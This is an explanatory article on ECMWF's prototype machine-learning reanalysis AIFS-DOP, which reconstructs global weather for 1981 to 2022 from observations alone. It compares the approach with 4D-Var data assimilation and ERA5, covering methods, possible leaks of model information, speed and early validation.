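# ECMWF's machine-learning reanalysis of the atmosphere from observations alone

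## How past weather is reconstructed with a physical model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used machine learning to produce a reanalysis of the global atmosphere from 1981 to 2022, which Peter Lean, Ewan Pinnington and colleagues described in a preprint in July 2026. A reanalysis is a gap-free, gridded record of past weather, made by processing archived observations with one fixed system. That system normally includes a numerical weather prediction (NWP) model, which simulates how the atmosphere changes by solving physical equations. The ECMWF scientists instead trained a machine-learning model, AIFS-DOP, on observations and used it to estimate the state of the atmosphere every six hours on a global grid of about 112 km. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*, they wanted to know whether a model can reconstruct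 the complete atmosphere from sparse and uneven measurements without using ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, or any other reanalysis as a training target. ECMWF presents the result as a proof of concept and a possible complement to ERA5.

### Why observations leave gaps

A weather station measures pressure, temperature and humidity at one point near the ground, often only every three hours. Ships and buoys take similar measurements at sea, wherever they are. Radiosondes, instruments carried by balloons, measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise, but only above the sites that launch them. Aircraft add measurements along air routes, many of them at cruising level. These instruments all measure the weather directly, but they leave large areas unobserved, especially over the oceans.

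Satellites cover the whole globe, but they measure radiance rather than temperature or humidity. Radiance is the radiation that reaches the instrument from the air and surface below. McNally, Lessig and colleagues explain in *Red sky at night... producing weather forecasts directly from observations* that this radiation comes from broad vertical layers, so a downward-looking satellite cannot resolve fine vertical detail. Each radiance also depends on several things, including temperature, humidity and cloud, so quite different columns of air can produce the same reading.

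The supply of observations has also grown. ERA5 uses about 17,000 a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021, according to *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026).

Even 26 million observations a day are not enough to determine the state of the atmosphere. ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km and 137 vertical levels, which gives roughly 530,000 columns of air and about 73 million grid boxes. With temperature, humidity and two wind components in each box, there are about 290 million unknowns but only around 13 million observations in a 12-hour period, many of which overlap. *Data assimilation concepts and methods* (Bouttier and Courtier, 1999) describes the problem as under-determined because the data are sparse and only indirectly related to the quantities wanted, although dense data can over-determine the answer locally. Any method that produces a complete map therefore needs information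 beyond these observations.

### Data assimilation, step by step

Weather centres bring in a forecast. Data assimilation is the weighted combination of observations with a short model forecast, and its product is an analysis, an estimate of the full atmospheric state at one moment. The procedure runs in a cycle:

1. The NWP model starts from the previous analysis and runs a few hours forward. This short forecast, called the background, has a value for every variable in every grid box.
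2. An observation operator converts the background into what each instrument ought to have measured. For a weather station this is little more than interpolation to the site. For a satellite it is a calculation of how radiation would pass through the model's temperature, humidity and cloud.
3. The system subtracts this expected value from the real measurement. Meteorologists call the difference a departure.
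4. The system adjusts the background to shrink the departures, trusting each source according to its expected error.
5. The adjusted state is the analysis, and the next short forecast starts from it.

The cycle accumulates information over time. If a ship measures a storm on Monday, the model simulates the storm's movement across ocean where there are no observations, so Tuesday's background includes the storm even if nobody measured it again. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation describes the correction at each step as slight, because the background is already a skilful estimate based on all the earlier observations.

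A single temperature shows how the weighting works. Suppose the background forecast gives 280 K with a typical error of 1 K, and a thermometer reads 282 K with a typical error of 2 K. Assume also that neither is biased and that their errors are independent. The weights depend on the squared errors, which are 1 for the forecast and 4 for the measurement, so the analysis moves from the forecast towards the measurement by the fraction 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The two values differ by 2 K, so the correction is 0.4 K and the analysis is 280.4 K. Although the thermometer is less reliable than the forecast, including it reduces the expected error from 1 K to √(1 × 4/5), or about 0.89 K.

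The same answer comes out of a search for the temperature T that minimises a cost:

J(T) = ½ (T − 280)² / 1² + ½ (282 − T)² / 2²

Each term penalises distance from one source's value, measured in units of that source's error. The cost function is 0.5 at 280 K and 2 at 282 K, with a minimum of 0.4 at 280.4 K. *Least Squares Method*, a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, works through this kind of toy problem because the weighted average and the minimisation give identical results and the reasoning carries over to the full-sized methods.

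### The 4D-Var cost function

ERA5 uses a method called 4D-Var (four-dimensional variational data assimilation), which performs this minimisation for the whole atmosphere over a window of time. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, write the cost as

J(δx, δβ) = ½ δxᵀ B⁻¹ δx + ½ δβᵀ B_β⁻¹ δβ + ½ dᵀ R⁻¹ d

where

d = yₒ − H(x) − b(x, β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

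- J is the cost, a single number that 4D-Var makes as small as possible.
- x is the atmospheric state at the start of the window: every variable, at every level and location. The background state is x_b, and δx = x − x_b is the correction to it.
- β is a list of parameters that describe systematic errors in the instruments. Their previous estimate is β_b, and δβ = β − β_b is the change to it.
- yₒ holds all the observations in the window.
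- H is the observation operator. It runs the NWP model from the start of the window to the time of each observation and then computes the observed quantity, such as a radiance.
- b is the estimated instrument bias for each observation.
- d is the remaining misfit between the observations and their modelled equivalents.
- B, B_β and R are covariance matrices. They hold the expected sizes of the errors in the background, the bias parameters and the observations, and how those errors vary together.
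- The superscript ᵀ means transpose and ⁻¹ means matrix inverse.

Hersbach and colleagues leave out a minor term that damps spurious waves in the correction. The toy problem above is a case of this formula with one grid point and one unbiased thermometer, where B is 1, R is 4 and H(x) is x.

B links different places and different variables, which allows an observation to correct more than its own grid box. If a radiosonde shows that the background is too cold at one point, B determines how far the warming correction spreads into the surrounding air and what change in wind goes with it.

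H contains the forecast model, so a measurement at 20:00 can correct the state at 09:00. 4D-Var looks for a starting state from which the model arrives at the right value eleven hours later. The method can also extract information about quantities that no instrument measured. Hersbach and colleagues give the example of wind, which 4D-Var can infer from the movement of humidity, cloud or rain across a sequence of satellite measurements.

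ERA5 searches for the minimum in three rounds. Each round uses a simplified, linear version of the model on a coarser grid to find a better starting state, then runs the full model again from that state. The result is a model trajectory, a continuous run of the NWP model that fits the observations as closely as their errors justify. Within each window, ERA5 therefore contains only weather that the model could have produced.

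### ERA5

ECMWF produces ERA5 for the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. According to ECMWF, the dataset covers January 1940 to the present and provides hourly estimates on a 31 km grid, from the surface up to 80 km. It uses the same 2016 version of the forecasting system throughout. Archived operational analyses would be a poor substitute because ECMWF changes its operational model once or twice a year, and Bell notes that each change can put an artificial jump into the record.

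The assimilation windows last 12 hours, from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00. ERA5 takes its hourly values from the fitted trajectory inside each window. Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* lists small systematic jumps between windows, at 10:00 and 22:00 UTC, in variables such as near-surface wind.

To estimate the uncertainty in ERA5, ECMWF also ran the assimilation ten times on a coarser grid of 63 km. Nine of the runs had random perturbations in the observations, the sea-surface conditions and the model. The runs differ more where the observations constrain the atmosphere less, and their spread narrows over the decades as more observations become available. Bell describes the spread as a guide to uncertainty in the weather on a given day, not in the long-term average. According to the Climate Data Guide, it is probably too small, which makes ERA5 look more certain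 than it is.

Reconstructing weather with a physical model takes a lot of computing. Hersbach and colleagues report that ERA5 production typically completed six to nine days of weather per day. At that rate, a single run over the 42 years from 1981 to 2022 would have taken roughly five to seven years, so ECMWF split the work into parallel streams to finish sooner. AIFS-DOP, once trained, generated its 42 years in one working day. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer system's advantage, since its grid is much coarser, its output is six-hourly and the working day does not include training.

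ERA5 has over 200,000 users, by Bell's count, including the developers of most of the leading AI weather models, such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and ECMWF's own AIFS. It appeals to them because it provides complete maps at regular intervals, which are the most convenient data for training a machine-learning model. According to the textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), researchers also expect a reanalysis to contain less model error than a raw forecast, because observations have corrected it.

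This dependence extends to evaluation. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, required the AI part of every entry to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and also scored the output against ERA5. The paper acknowledges that observations poorly constrain some of ERA5's variables, such as rainfall, and some of its climate trends. An AI model that reproduced ERA5's errors in those quantities would score better than one that avoided them.

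### The case for trying another way

The main worry about a conventional reanalysis is what it shows where there are no observations. In those places nothing in the cost function pulls the state away from the background, so the map shows what the NWP model predicts. The problem is acute for Mars. *MarsNet* (2026) argues that where data are sparse, a reanalysis cannot be more independent than its model, and concludes that none of the three existing Mars reanalyses is an obvious truth on which to train a machine-learning model. Earth has far better coverage, but not everywhere or in every decade. ERA5 had few observations in the Southern Hemisphere in the 1950s, and it has none in the mesosphere, the region above the stratosphere that its highest levels reach.

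NWP models introduce errors of their own. Many processes, such as turbulence and convection, are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas called parametrizations, which McNally and colleagues regard as a considerable source of uncertainty. The assimilation can also attribute an error to the wrong source. Bell gives an example from the lower stratosphere, where the model was too cold and the bias correction treated part of the difference as satellite error.

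Another difficulty is that the method depends on B and R, which describe how wrong each source is, and nobody knows this exactly. In the toy problem, if the forecast's real error were 2 K instead of 1 K, the best estimate would be 281 K instead of 280.4 K. *GraphDOP* (Mihai Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECMWF model that learned to forecast up to five days ahead from observations alone. The paper lists what specialists have to specify and tune for 4D-Var: the error covariances, the observation operators, the linearised versions of the model, a bias correction for each instrument and a description of the model's own errors.

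ERA5's documentation shows how much judgement this involves. Its designers treated most observation errors as uncorrelated with one another. They raised the assumed errors of stratospheric radiosonde temperatures by 20 to 30% compared with ERA-Interim, the previous reanalysis. They compiled blacklists of instruments, channels and regions to exclude. For B they blended a long-term average, B_cli, with an estimate from the ten-member ensemble, B_EDA:

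B = (1 − α) B_cli + α B_EDA

The weight α was meant to rise from 0.15 for the largest weather patterns to 0.74 for the smallest. Hersbach and colleagues report that it was mistakenly left at 0.15 for every scale in data produced before March 2017, which affected January 2000 to June 2005 and January 2010 to October 2014. The mistake had only a minor effect on the main fields and a larger one on the ensemble spread. The minor effect on the main fields is fairly reassuring about ERA5, but the mistake illustrates how many settings people have to get right.

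*AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) states that ERA5's 4D-Var assimilates less than 5% of the available observations. The 26 million observations that ERA5 used daily in 2021 are a similar share, about 3%, of the roughly 800 million a day that ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) gives as the centre's current intake. *AI-DOP*, an earlier newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, attributes the low use of data to simplified observation operators, the difficulty of representing uncertainties and the volume of satellite data. Visible-light images, for example, clearly show weather systems moving, but the path of visible light through the atmosphere is so complicated that global NWP systems did not assimilate these images when McNally and colleagues wrote. Assimilation systems also struggle to make full use of radiances affected by cloud or the land surface.

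The 5% figure needs some care because it comes from the team building the alternative and counts observations, not information. Neighbouring satellite pixels often record nearly the same air, and a system that ignores most error correlations would become overconfident if it used them all. The other 95% therefore does not hold nineteen times as much information about the weather. Dropping 4D-Var does not bring all of it into use, either. Bell puts ERA5's total so far at over 130 billion observations, which at less than 5% would imply an archive of more than 2.6 trillion. An article in ECMWF Newsletter No. 182 reported in 2025 that staff had prepared over 250 billion observations for machine learning. That is nearly double ERA5's total but less than a tenth of such an archive, if both counts define an observation in the same way.

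AI models trained on ERA5 inherit its errors. In *Learning from nature* (2025), Peter Lean and colleagues give this as a reason to train on observations alone, along with simpler operation and scientific curiosity. McNally and colleagues had earlier argued that a network trained to imitate 4D-Var would be much faster, but would inherit the physical model's biases and could never surpass the analyses it copied.

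### What the physical model contributes

The NWP model does, however, provide much that observations alone cannot, and Lean and colleagues credit reanalyses with complete coverage and physically consistent fields. Addressing the wind-energy industry, ECMWF scientist Poli (2013) said that models link variables and enforce balance and conservation. He placed reanalysis between a record from observations alone, which grossly exaggerates the discontinuities in the atmosphere, and one from a model alone, which grossly exaggerates its continuity.

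Cressman analysis, an older method, sets grid values near an observation equal to the observed value and reduces the correction with distance. Bouttier and Courtier explain that this proved unsatisfactory because nothing in the method enforces known physical relationships such as hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above. Random measurement errors can therefore create features that no real atmosphere would have, and the wind and pressure fields can be inconsistent with each other even when every measurement is reasonable.

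The physical model can also reconstruct the whole atmosphere from a small number of observations. For ERA-20C, a reanalysis of 1900 to 2010, ECMWF assimilated only surface pressure and winds over the sea. The model calculated the rest of the atmosphere, including the jet streams, from those surface measurements. This is probably the best argument for keeping the equations, but it is also an extreme case of the dependence on the model that critics worry about. An error in how the model connects the surface to the upper air would pass directly into the record.

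A machine-learning reanalysis also has to fill in regions without observations. AIFS-DOP does this with relationships learned from other places and times, which can be wrong too. Its errors will differ from those of a physical model, so the two records can be used to check each other. But an NWP model has physical balances built in, whereas AIFS-DOP must learn them from scattered, imperfect data. *MarsNet*, which has far fewer observations to learn from, keeps the structure of classical data assimilation and lets learning adjust it only where observations constrain the result.

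## How AIFS-DOP turns observations into a global map

AIFS-DOP is a forecasting model that ECMWF scientists used to reconstruct past weather. It learned to predict observations from earlier ones, which also lets it estimate the weather where nobody took a measurement. Several features of the prototype reanalysis come from the model's origin in forecasting; for example, each map uses only observations from earlier hours.

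### From a proposal to AIFS-DOP

McNally and colleagues proposed the approach in the winter of 2023/24, and ECMWF named the research programme AI-DOP, short for Artificial Intelligence–Direct Observation Prediction. The successful AI forecasting models of the time had learned from ERA5 and needed a conventional analysis to start each forecast. The operational version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecasting system, still needs one. In slides from April 2026, ECMWF calls this a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var. As a practical reason to look for an alternative, ECMWF cites an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better forecast models could extend useful forecasts by one to two days, and better starting conditions by four to five.

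The first results followed in July 2024. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* described a neural network that took in raw observations and predicted what instruments would measure 12 hours later. It could make predictions for any location, even one without an instrument, which a reanalysis needs to do.

In December 2024, GraphDOP extended the forecast range from 12 hours to five days. It is a graph neural network, which passes information along links between neighbouring points, so it can handle observations at irregular positions. It condensed a 12-hour window of observations into a single internal state and made its forecasts from that. By April 2025 the training archive held about 81 billion reports, or 7 terabytes, according to ECMWF workshop slides. The ECMWF Newsletter described the programme's forecasts as the first to be skilful several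 days ahead without using a physical model, analysis or reanalysis.

In June 2026, Pinnington and colleagues introduced AIFS-DOP, which moved the method onto the network design behind AIFS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) had trained that design on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses, but Pinnington and colleagues trained it on observations instead. Adopting this design also let them use Anemoi, an open-source framework that ECMWF and European national weather services built for preparing datasets and for training and running models.

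ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the current AI-DOP model uses a grid for both its input observations and its predictions, whereas GraphDOP handled observations at their own positions. The current model also steps through five six-hour windows, 30 hours in all, instead of the single 12-hour window GraphDOP used.

### Collecting and checking the observations

ECMWF trained the prototype on what its article calls a carefully curated dataset of conventional and satellite observations. The article does not list the instruments, but ECMWF has published a list for the AI-DOP system that it now runs in real time:

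- microwave sounders (AMSU-A, ATMS and MHS), which measure radiation related to temperature and humidity, even through most cloud
- infrared sounders (IASI and CrIS), which resolve more vertical detail but cannot see through thick cloud
- ASCAT, a satellite radar that measures how rough the sea is, from which processing centres work out the wind
- radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites
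- atmospheric motion vectors, which are winds inferred by tracking clouds or moisture in satellite images
- weather stations, ships, buoys, radiosondes and aircraft.

ECMWF describes this as a limited subset of the available observations. Weather stations, ships, buoys, radiosondes and aircraft were already reporting in 1981, but the satellite instrument AMSU-A first flew in 1998 and IASI in 2006. Because the record begins in 1981, it has to rely on older satellite instruments for its first two decades, and the model must handle inputs that appear and disappear.

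In the real-time system, software called SAPP collects reports in many formats and converts them into a common one. AI-DOP and 4D-Var use the same repository of observations. ECMWF then converts the observations into a form the network can read.

The observations also need quality control to remove bad data, such as readings from a broken sensor or a ship with the wrong coordinates. 4D-Var can compare each observation with the background forecast, and one that lies very far from it is probably wrong. AI-DOP does not run a physical forecast, so it needs other checks. It could compare observations with its own predictions, and the April 2025 slides suggest real-time quality control as a possible application. The team was still improving its quality control at that stage, and ECMWF still names it as a challenge for the real-time system.

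Placing observations on a grid simplifies the computing but loses detail. A cell 112 km across covers about 12,500 square kilometres, a little less than Northern Ireland, so a valley station and a mountain station can fall in the same cell, and a single value cannot describe conditions at both. For most measured quantities, most cells are empty in any six-hour window.

### Encoding, processing and decoding

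The network has three parts. The encoder converts the observations into a latent representation, an array of numbers spread over the globe that stands for the state of the atmosphere. The network learns during training to produce numbers that help it make good predictions, and nobody assigns them meanings such as temperature or wind.

A shared internal state allows different instruments to contribute to one estimate. If a balloon and a satellite measure the same column of air, both affect the same set of numbers, even though one reports temperature and the other radiance. In 4D-Var, the observation operator uses the physics of radiation to relate temperature to radiance, and the matrix B determines how a correction spreads to other places and variables. AIFS-DOP has to learn both relationships from examples.

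The processor then computes how the state develops. In AIFS it is a transformer, a network that calculates how much each point should draw on information from other points. Comparing every point with every other would take a lot of computation, so AIFS compares each point only with others in a sliding window. Information can still travel beyond the window because the processor repeats the operation over several layers.

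The decoder turns the internal state back into measurable quantities. GraphDOP's decoder takes a place and time and returns what an instrument there would measure. AIFS-DOP's decoder returns a value for every grid cell. ECMWF describes these values as predictions in observation space, which means a temperature on the map is the model's estimate of what a thermometer would have read.

For each forecast, the real-time model processes its five windows in order. The prototype also uses the preceding 30 hours for each analysis. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows of past observations* (Morzfeld and Hodyss, 2026) reports that Pinnington and colleagues call the early passes a warm-up. During the warm-up, the model produces a full estimate of the state and then processes it further. This resembles the data assimilation cycle, with the model's last estimate as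 the background, but AIFS-DOP starts again for each analysis, while ERA5's cycle continues for years.

### The training objective

Morzfeld and Hodyss write the goal of direct observation prediction as a probability distribution:

p(yₖ₊₁ | yₖ₋ₘ, …, yₖ)

Here yₖ is the set of observations in window k, and m sets how many earlier windows the model receives. The expression is the probability of the next observations given the recent ones. Unlike the cost function in 4D-Var, it does not contain the atmospheric state x. The network constructs the state only as a means of predicting the observations well.

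AIFS-DOP makes a single prediction and does not generate the whole distribution. ECMWF's article does not give the exact loss, the score that training reduces, and it names loss functions among the things to improve. In its simplest form, a loss for gridded observations would be

L(θ) = Σ m w (y − ŷ)² / Σ m w

where

- θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, called its weights
- each sum runs over all times, grid cells and measured quantities
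- y is the observed value and ŷ is the network's prediction of it
- m is 1 where an observation exists and 0 where none does
- w sets the importance of each measured quantity, so that millions of satellite pixels do not drown out a few hundred balloons.

Suppose the model predicts temperatures of 281 K, 275 K and 290 K in three cells. Stations in the first and third cells measure 280 K and 292 K, and the second cell has no station. If the two measurements are weighted equally, the loss is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. The loss would be the same if the model had predicted 200 K in the second cell, because there is no measurement there to compare with.

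Training repeats this calculation over the archive and adjusts θ slightly each time to reduce the loss. 4D-Var also minimises a misfit to observations, but it does so by adjusting the atmospheric state, and it starts again for every 12-hour window. AIFS-DOP adjusts the network instead, and only during training. Producing an analysis afterwards takes only a few passes through the network, which is the main reason it is so fast.

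Predicting later observations also helps the network avoid learning random measurement error. If a thermometer's errors are independent from one reading to the next, they can't be predicted from earlier data, so the network does best by predicting the true temperature. But the network can learn persistent errors. If one type of balloon always reads 0.5 K too warm, the network can lower its loss by adding 0.5 K to its predictions wherever that type is used. 4D-Var has explicit parameters for instrument bias, whereas AIFS-DOP would have to detect the bias from disagreements between instruments.

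### Filling cells that have no observations

The loss excludes cells without observations, but the model still produces plausible values there because the network applies the same learned relationships across the globe. It cannot learn a separate rule for each cell and hour, so what it learns where there are observations also determines its output elsewhere.

In a simplified example with one satellite channel, a reading of 240 K at balloon sites tends to occur with an air temperature of 262 K at a given height, and a reading of 244 K with 266 K. If the satellite reads 242 K over a stretch of ocean without balloon measurements, the network can estimate an air temperature of 264 K at that height. The real network uses many channels at once and also takes account of neighbouring areas and previous hours.

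The estimate over the ocean is also partly supervised. Satellites pass over every part of the globe, so if the network must also predict their radiances, the loss penalises errors in the internal state over the ocean as well as over land. Ships, aircraft and drifting buoys supply occasional direct measurements in cells that are usually empty. *MarsNet* notes that in GraphDOP experiments, a network trained on a single infrared instrument could still infer jet streams and surface pressure patterns.

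The method is weakest for quantities that have little effect on radiances in regions that balloons and aircraft rarely sample, such as fine vertical structure over the Southern Ocean. The network applies relationships learned from better-observed regions, which may not hold there, and errors would have very little effect on the training loss.

Training with a squared-error loss also tends to make the maps smooth. Suppose the observations leave two equally likely positions for a storm, and the pressure in one cell is 980 hPa if the storm is there and 1,010 hPa if it is not. Predicting 980 hPa gives an error of 0 or 30 hPa and an average squared error of 450, while predicting 995 hPa always gives an error of 15 hPa and an average squared error of 225. The network therefore minimizes its loss by drawing a weak low over both positions, which matches neither possibility. An ensemble of separate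 estimates could show both possibilities, but AIFS-DOP gives one estimate.

### The prototype's settings

The prototype's maps cover 1981 to 2022 at six-hour intervals. Each has roughly 40,000 columns of air, compared with about 530,000 in ERA5. ECMWF's published results include temperature, wind, relative humidity, sea-surface temperature and geopotential height, the height at which pressure has a given value. One map shows the 50 hPa level, about 20 km up, so the dataset extends well into the stratosphere.

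ECMWF's article does not give the full list of levels or the years used for training. The training years matter because a network can, to some degree, memorise its training data. If a particular winter was used for training, the weights were adjusted to fit observations from the whole winter, including those made after each analysis time. The model might then reconstruct that winter better than one outside the training data, which would make its accuracy in training years a poor guide to its accuracy in other years. The maps would not be wrong as a result, and a reanalysis can use any past observation. Comparing accuracy in the two groups of years would show whether the effect is large.

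### The limits of using the preceding 30 hours

Meteorologists reconstructing past weather can also draw on observations made after the time they are reconstructing. For example, a ship's report of a deep low at 15:00 is good evidence about the pressure nearby at 12:00. AIFS-DOP cannot use that report for its 12:00 analysis because its inputs stop at the analysis time. ERA5 can, because it uses all the observations in a 12-hour window together, and both times fall in the same window. Its windows start at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC, so its analyses for 00:00 and 12:00 use nine hours of later observations, and those for 06:00 and 18:00 use three.

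AIFS-DOP also uses no observations more than 30 hours old, whereas in ERA5 a week-old measurement can still have a slight influence through the chain of short forecasts. ECMWF gives the 30-hour figure for both the reanalysis and the real-time forecasts, although Morzfeld and Hodyss describe the input as covering two days.

Morzfeld and Hodyss give a reason to expect that the second loss is small. They used the known result that in a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, the influence of old measurements decays exponentially. In their experiments with a single variable, neural networks that received a short window of past observations came close to the best possible accuracy, while networks with little or no memory did worse. They warn against drawing firm conclusions about the real atmosphere from such a simple system.

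In the same kind of system, a short memory would do more harm when measurements are noisier. Suppose a temperature changes at random by about 1 K from one six-hour window to the next, and each window brings one measurement. With a typical measurement error of 1.4 K, the Kalman filter eventually gives the newest measurement half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. With an error of 4.5 K, the newest measurement gets only a fifth, and the filter relies much more on older ones. The table gives the consequences.

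| Typical measurement error | Weight on measurements outside the latest five windows | Error using all measurements up to now | Error using later measurements too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 K | 3% | 1.0 K | 0.8 K |
| 4.5 K | 33% | 2.0 K | 1.5 K |

In this example, both restrictions matter more when observations are poor. A 30-hour limit removes very little of the weight when measurements are good, but a third of it when they are bad. Later measurements reduce the error by 18% in the good case and by 25% in the bad one. Old information goes out of date faster in the real atmosphere because it is chaotic, so a third is probably too high. The limits are still likely to matter most over remote oceans and in the early 1980s, where a reanalysis has the least data.

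Chaos limits the value of later observations too. Morzfeld and Hodyss show mathematically that an observation's influence on the state at a time Δt earlier decays roughly as e^(−λΔt), where λ is the rate at which small errors grow. If small errors double in a day and a half, the influence halves over the same period. The first day and a half of later data would therefore account for about half of the total influence. AIFS-DOP currently uses none of that data.

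ECMWF could let a future version use later observations too, but it would need to change the training as well as the input. The current training works because the input excludes the observations the network must predict. If the input also covered the time of those observations, the network could lower its loss by copying them, so the scientists would have to hide some observations and score the network on those. *MarsNet* also uses only past observations, although it has no real-time deadline either.

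### What "without reanalysis" rules out

ECMWF states that AIFS-DOP does not use ERA5 or another reanalysis as a training target. Describing AI-DOP in general, ECMWF (2025) said in conference slides that training uses no model fields, observation operators or dynamical equations, and in its article on the real-time system it also said that forecasts do not start from analyses. Morzfeld and Hodyss go further and call direct observation prediction truly "model-free".

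These statements rule out the most important form of dependence, which would be training the network to reproduce complete maps from a physical model. If AIFS-DOP and ERA5 both place a storm over the same empty stretch of ocean, AIFS-DOP cannot have learned to do so by copying ERA5's map.

*MarsNet* uses a stricter definition of a model trained only on observations. It allows no reanalysis, climate-model run or gridded atmospheric product as an input, a training target, a starting state or a source of normalisation statistics (the averages and ranges used to rescale data), and it takes every file from the original instrument archive. The paper reports that its data still contain model information, because the software that derives temperatures from one Mars orbiter's measurements starts with a climatology from a climate model. Near the surface, the derived temperatures partly reflect that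 model.

Some satellite products for Earth raise the same problem, though raw radiances do not. To turn a cloud's movement into a wind measurement, a processing centre must estimate the cloud's height, usually by comparing its temperature with a temperature profile from an NWP forecast. One set of ASCAT radar measurements can fit several wind directions, and centres commonly use a forecast to choose between them. Both products are on ECMWF's list for the real-time system. If the reanalysis also used them, a little NWP information entered through its wind data.

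Balloon data can have more basic physics built in. Traditionally, software calculated the height of a pressure level from a radiosonde's temperature, humidity and pressure readings, assuming hydrostatic balance. The calculated heights satisfy that balance exactly, which would make it easier for a network trained on them to learn. The assumption comes from textbook physics, not from a weather model.

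Quality control is another possible way for a physical model to have influenced the network. Snell (2026), in *Behind every forecast*, describes ECMWF's continuous monitoring of incoming data for anomalies. Weather centres do much of this monitoring by comparing observations with short forecasts, and ERA5's blacklists drew on long experience of such comparisons. If the AI-DOP team used those lists, the observations the network received depended partly on a physical model. This should be harmless when it removes a broken sensor, but could be harmful where the model was wrong, because correct observations would then look suspicious. The *GraphDOP* paper rules out feedback from analyses and reanalyses, but ECMWF's article on the prototype does not describe how the scientists checked its data.

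A reanalysis can also influence a model when people use it to choose between versions. *MarsNet* includes a table showing whether each set of observations was used to stop training, choose among candidates or decide on code changes. ECMWF's article has no equivalent for AIFS-DOP, but the developers have certainly looked at ERA5. The 2025 slides compare gridded AI-DOP forecasts with it, and the AIFS design came from work on ERA5.

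This influence is limited, because picking the best of 16 versions conveys at most four bits of information (2⁴ = 16), far too little to transfer the positions of individual storms over four decades. But the choice could favour a version whose average climate happens to resemble ERA5's, so agreement with ERA5 on long-term averages is slightly weaker evidence than agreement on the weather of a given day.

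Of these routes, the derived winds deserve the most attention because they can bring forecast information into the data every day. ECMWF could measure their effect by training a second model without them. AIFS-DOP was trained without reanalysis, but until that test is done, calling it independent of all weather models would be too strong.

### What the speed comparison means

AIFS-DOP produced four analyses a day for the 15,340 days from 1981 to 2022, a total of 61,360, in one working day. If that working day lasted eight hours, it completed an analysis about every half second. ERA5 was produced at a rate of six to nine days of weather per day, so AIFS-DOP was about 1,700 to 2,600 times as fast, measured by elapsed time alone.

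Much of that ratio comes from AIFS-DOP's smaller output. ERA5 has about 13 times as many columns, and dividing by 13 reduces the advantage to a factor of between 130 and 200. ERA5 also includes ocean waves and gives hourly values. The hourly values are very useful to users but account for little of the computation, because a physical model has to advance in steps of minutes however often its results are saved.

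ERA5 also runs an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, which adds further computation. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) identifies the ensemble and the repeated minimisation as the two components that account for most of the computation in 4D-Var. AIFS-DOP uses neither, which saves computation, but without an ensemble it gives users no estimate of how far to trust each map.

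Elapsed time also depends on how many processors run at once. Each ERA5 analysis needs the previous one, so ECMWF can speed up production only by dividing the decades into streams that run in parallel, each of which needs time to settle after its start. An AIFS-DOP analysis needs only 30 hours of observations, so with enough processors a computer could run all 61,360 analyses at once. ECMWF does not report in its article how many processors it used. The working day is therefore a good measure of how long a scientist has to wait, but it gives little information about energy use or cost.

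The working day does not include training, and ECMWF's article gives no figure for the computing that training required. Training goes through the archive many times and usually takes far more computing than a single production run. The scientists must retrain the model whenever they change the network, the loss or the data. Preparing the observations also took years of work, but ERA5 needed most of the same archive, so this work does not favour either system.

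A finer grid would take longer, but probably not too long to be practical. ECMWF already runs a real-time version of AI-DOP at about 30 km. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of columns, a 42-year reanalysis at ERA5's resolution would take about 13 working days on the same computer, plus the time needed for training at that resolution. Physical reanalysis is also becoming more detailed. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives a 14 km grid for ERA5's successor. That is 64 times as many columns as the AIFS-DOP prototype has. ECMWF began producing ERA6 in 2026 and expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027.

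The speed is most useful for experiments. With a trained model, a scientist could remove one satellite from the input, regenerate four decades overnight and see where the maps change. With ERA5's system, the same experiment would take years or a large share of a supercomputer. The result would need careful interpretation because the network was trained on data that included that satellite, and a fair test of leaving it out might require retraining.

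## Comparison with ERA5 on average climate, storm tracks and four past events

The prototype generates 42 years of maps in a working day. To check their accuracy, ECMWF's scientists compared them with ERA5 on long-term averages, the variability caused by passing storms, El Niño and La Niña, and four well-known weather events. ECMWF's article presents the results as maps and descriptions, without error figures.

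Long-term averages are the easiest of these tests. If every temperature map had random errors of 3 K that lasted about five days, the error in a twenty-winter average would be only 3/√360, or about 0.16 K, because twenty winters contain about 360 five-day periods. Even a climate model that receives no weather observations can produce realistic averages. Long-term averages are good for finding systematic errors, but El Niño and the individual events are better evidence that AIFS-DOP follows the actual weather.

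### Average temperature and wind

For temperature, the scientists compared zonal means, which are averages around a circle of latitude:

[T](φ, p) = (1/N) Σ T(λᵢ, φ, p)

Here φ is latitude, p is pressure (used in place of height), and λᵢ are the longitudes of the N points on the latitude circle. The result is a cross-section of the atmosphere from pole to pole. ECMWF reports that AIFS-DOP's zonal means are generally close to ERA5's, with larger differences in some polar regions. Zonal means can miss regional errors, since an error of +2 K over the continents and −2 K over an equal area of ocean at the same latitude would cancel out.

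Errors cancel less near the poles because the circles of latitude are shorter. A circle at 80° latitude crosses about 60 cells of 112 km, compared with about 360 at the equator. Polar observations are also difficult to interpret. Radiances are plentiful because many weather satellites pass near the poles on every orbit. However, snow and ice emit varying amounts of microwave radiation, and a cold cloud can look much like the ice beneath it in the infrared. Balloon measurements would help the network separate these effects, but only a dozen or so Antarctic stations launch balloons, and most are on the coast. ERA5 uses the same hard-to-interpret observations, so some of the polar difference may be error in ERA5.

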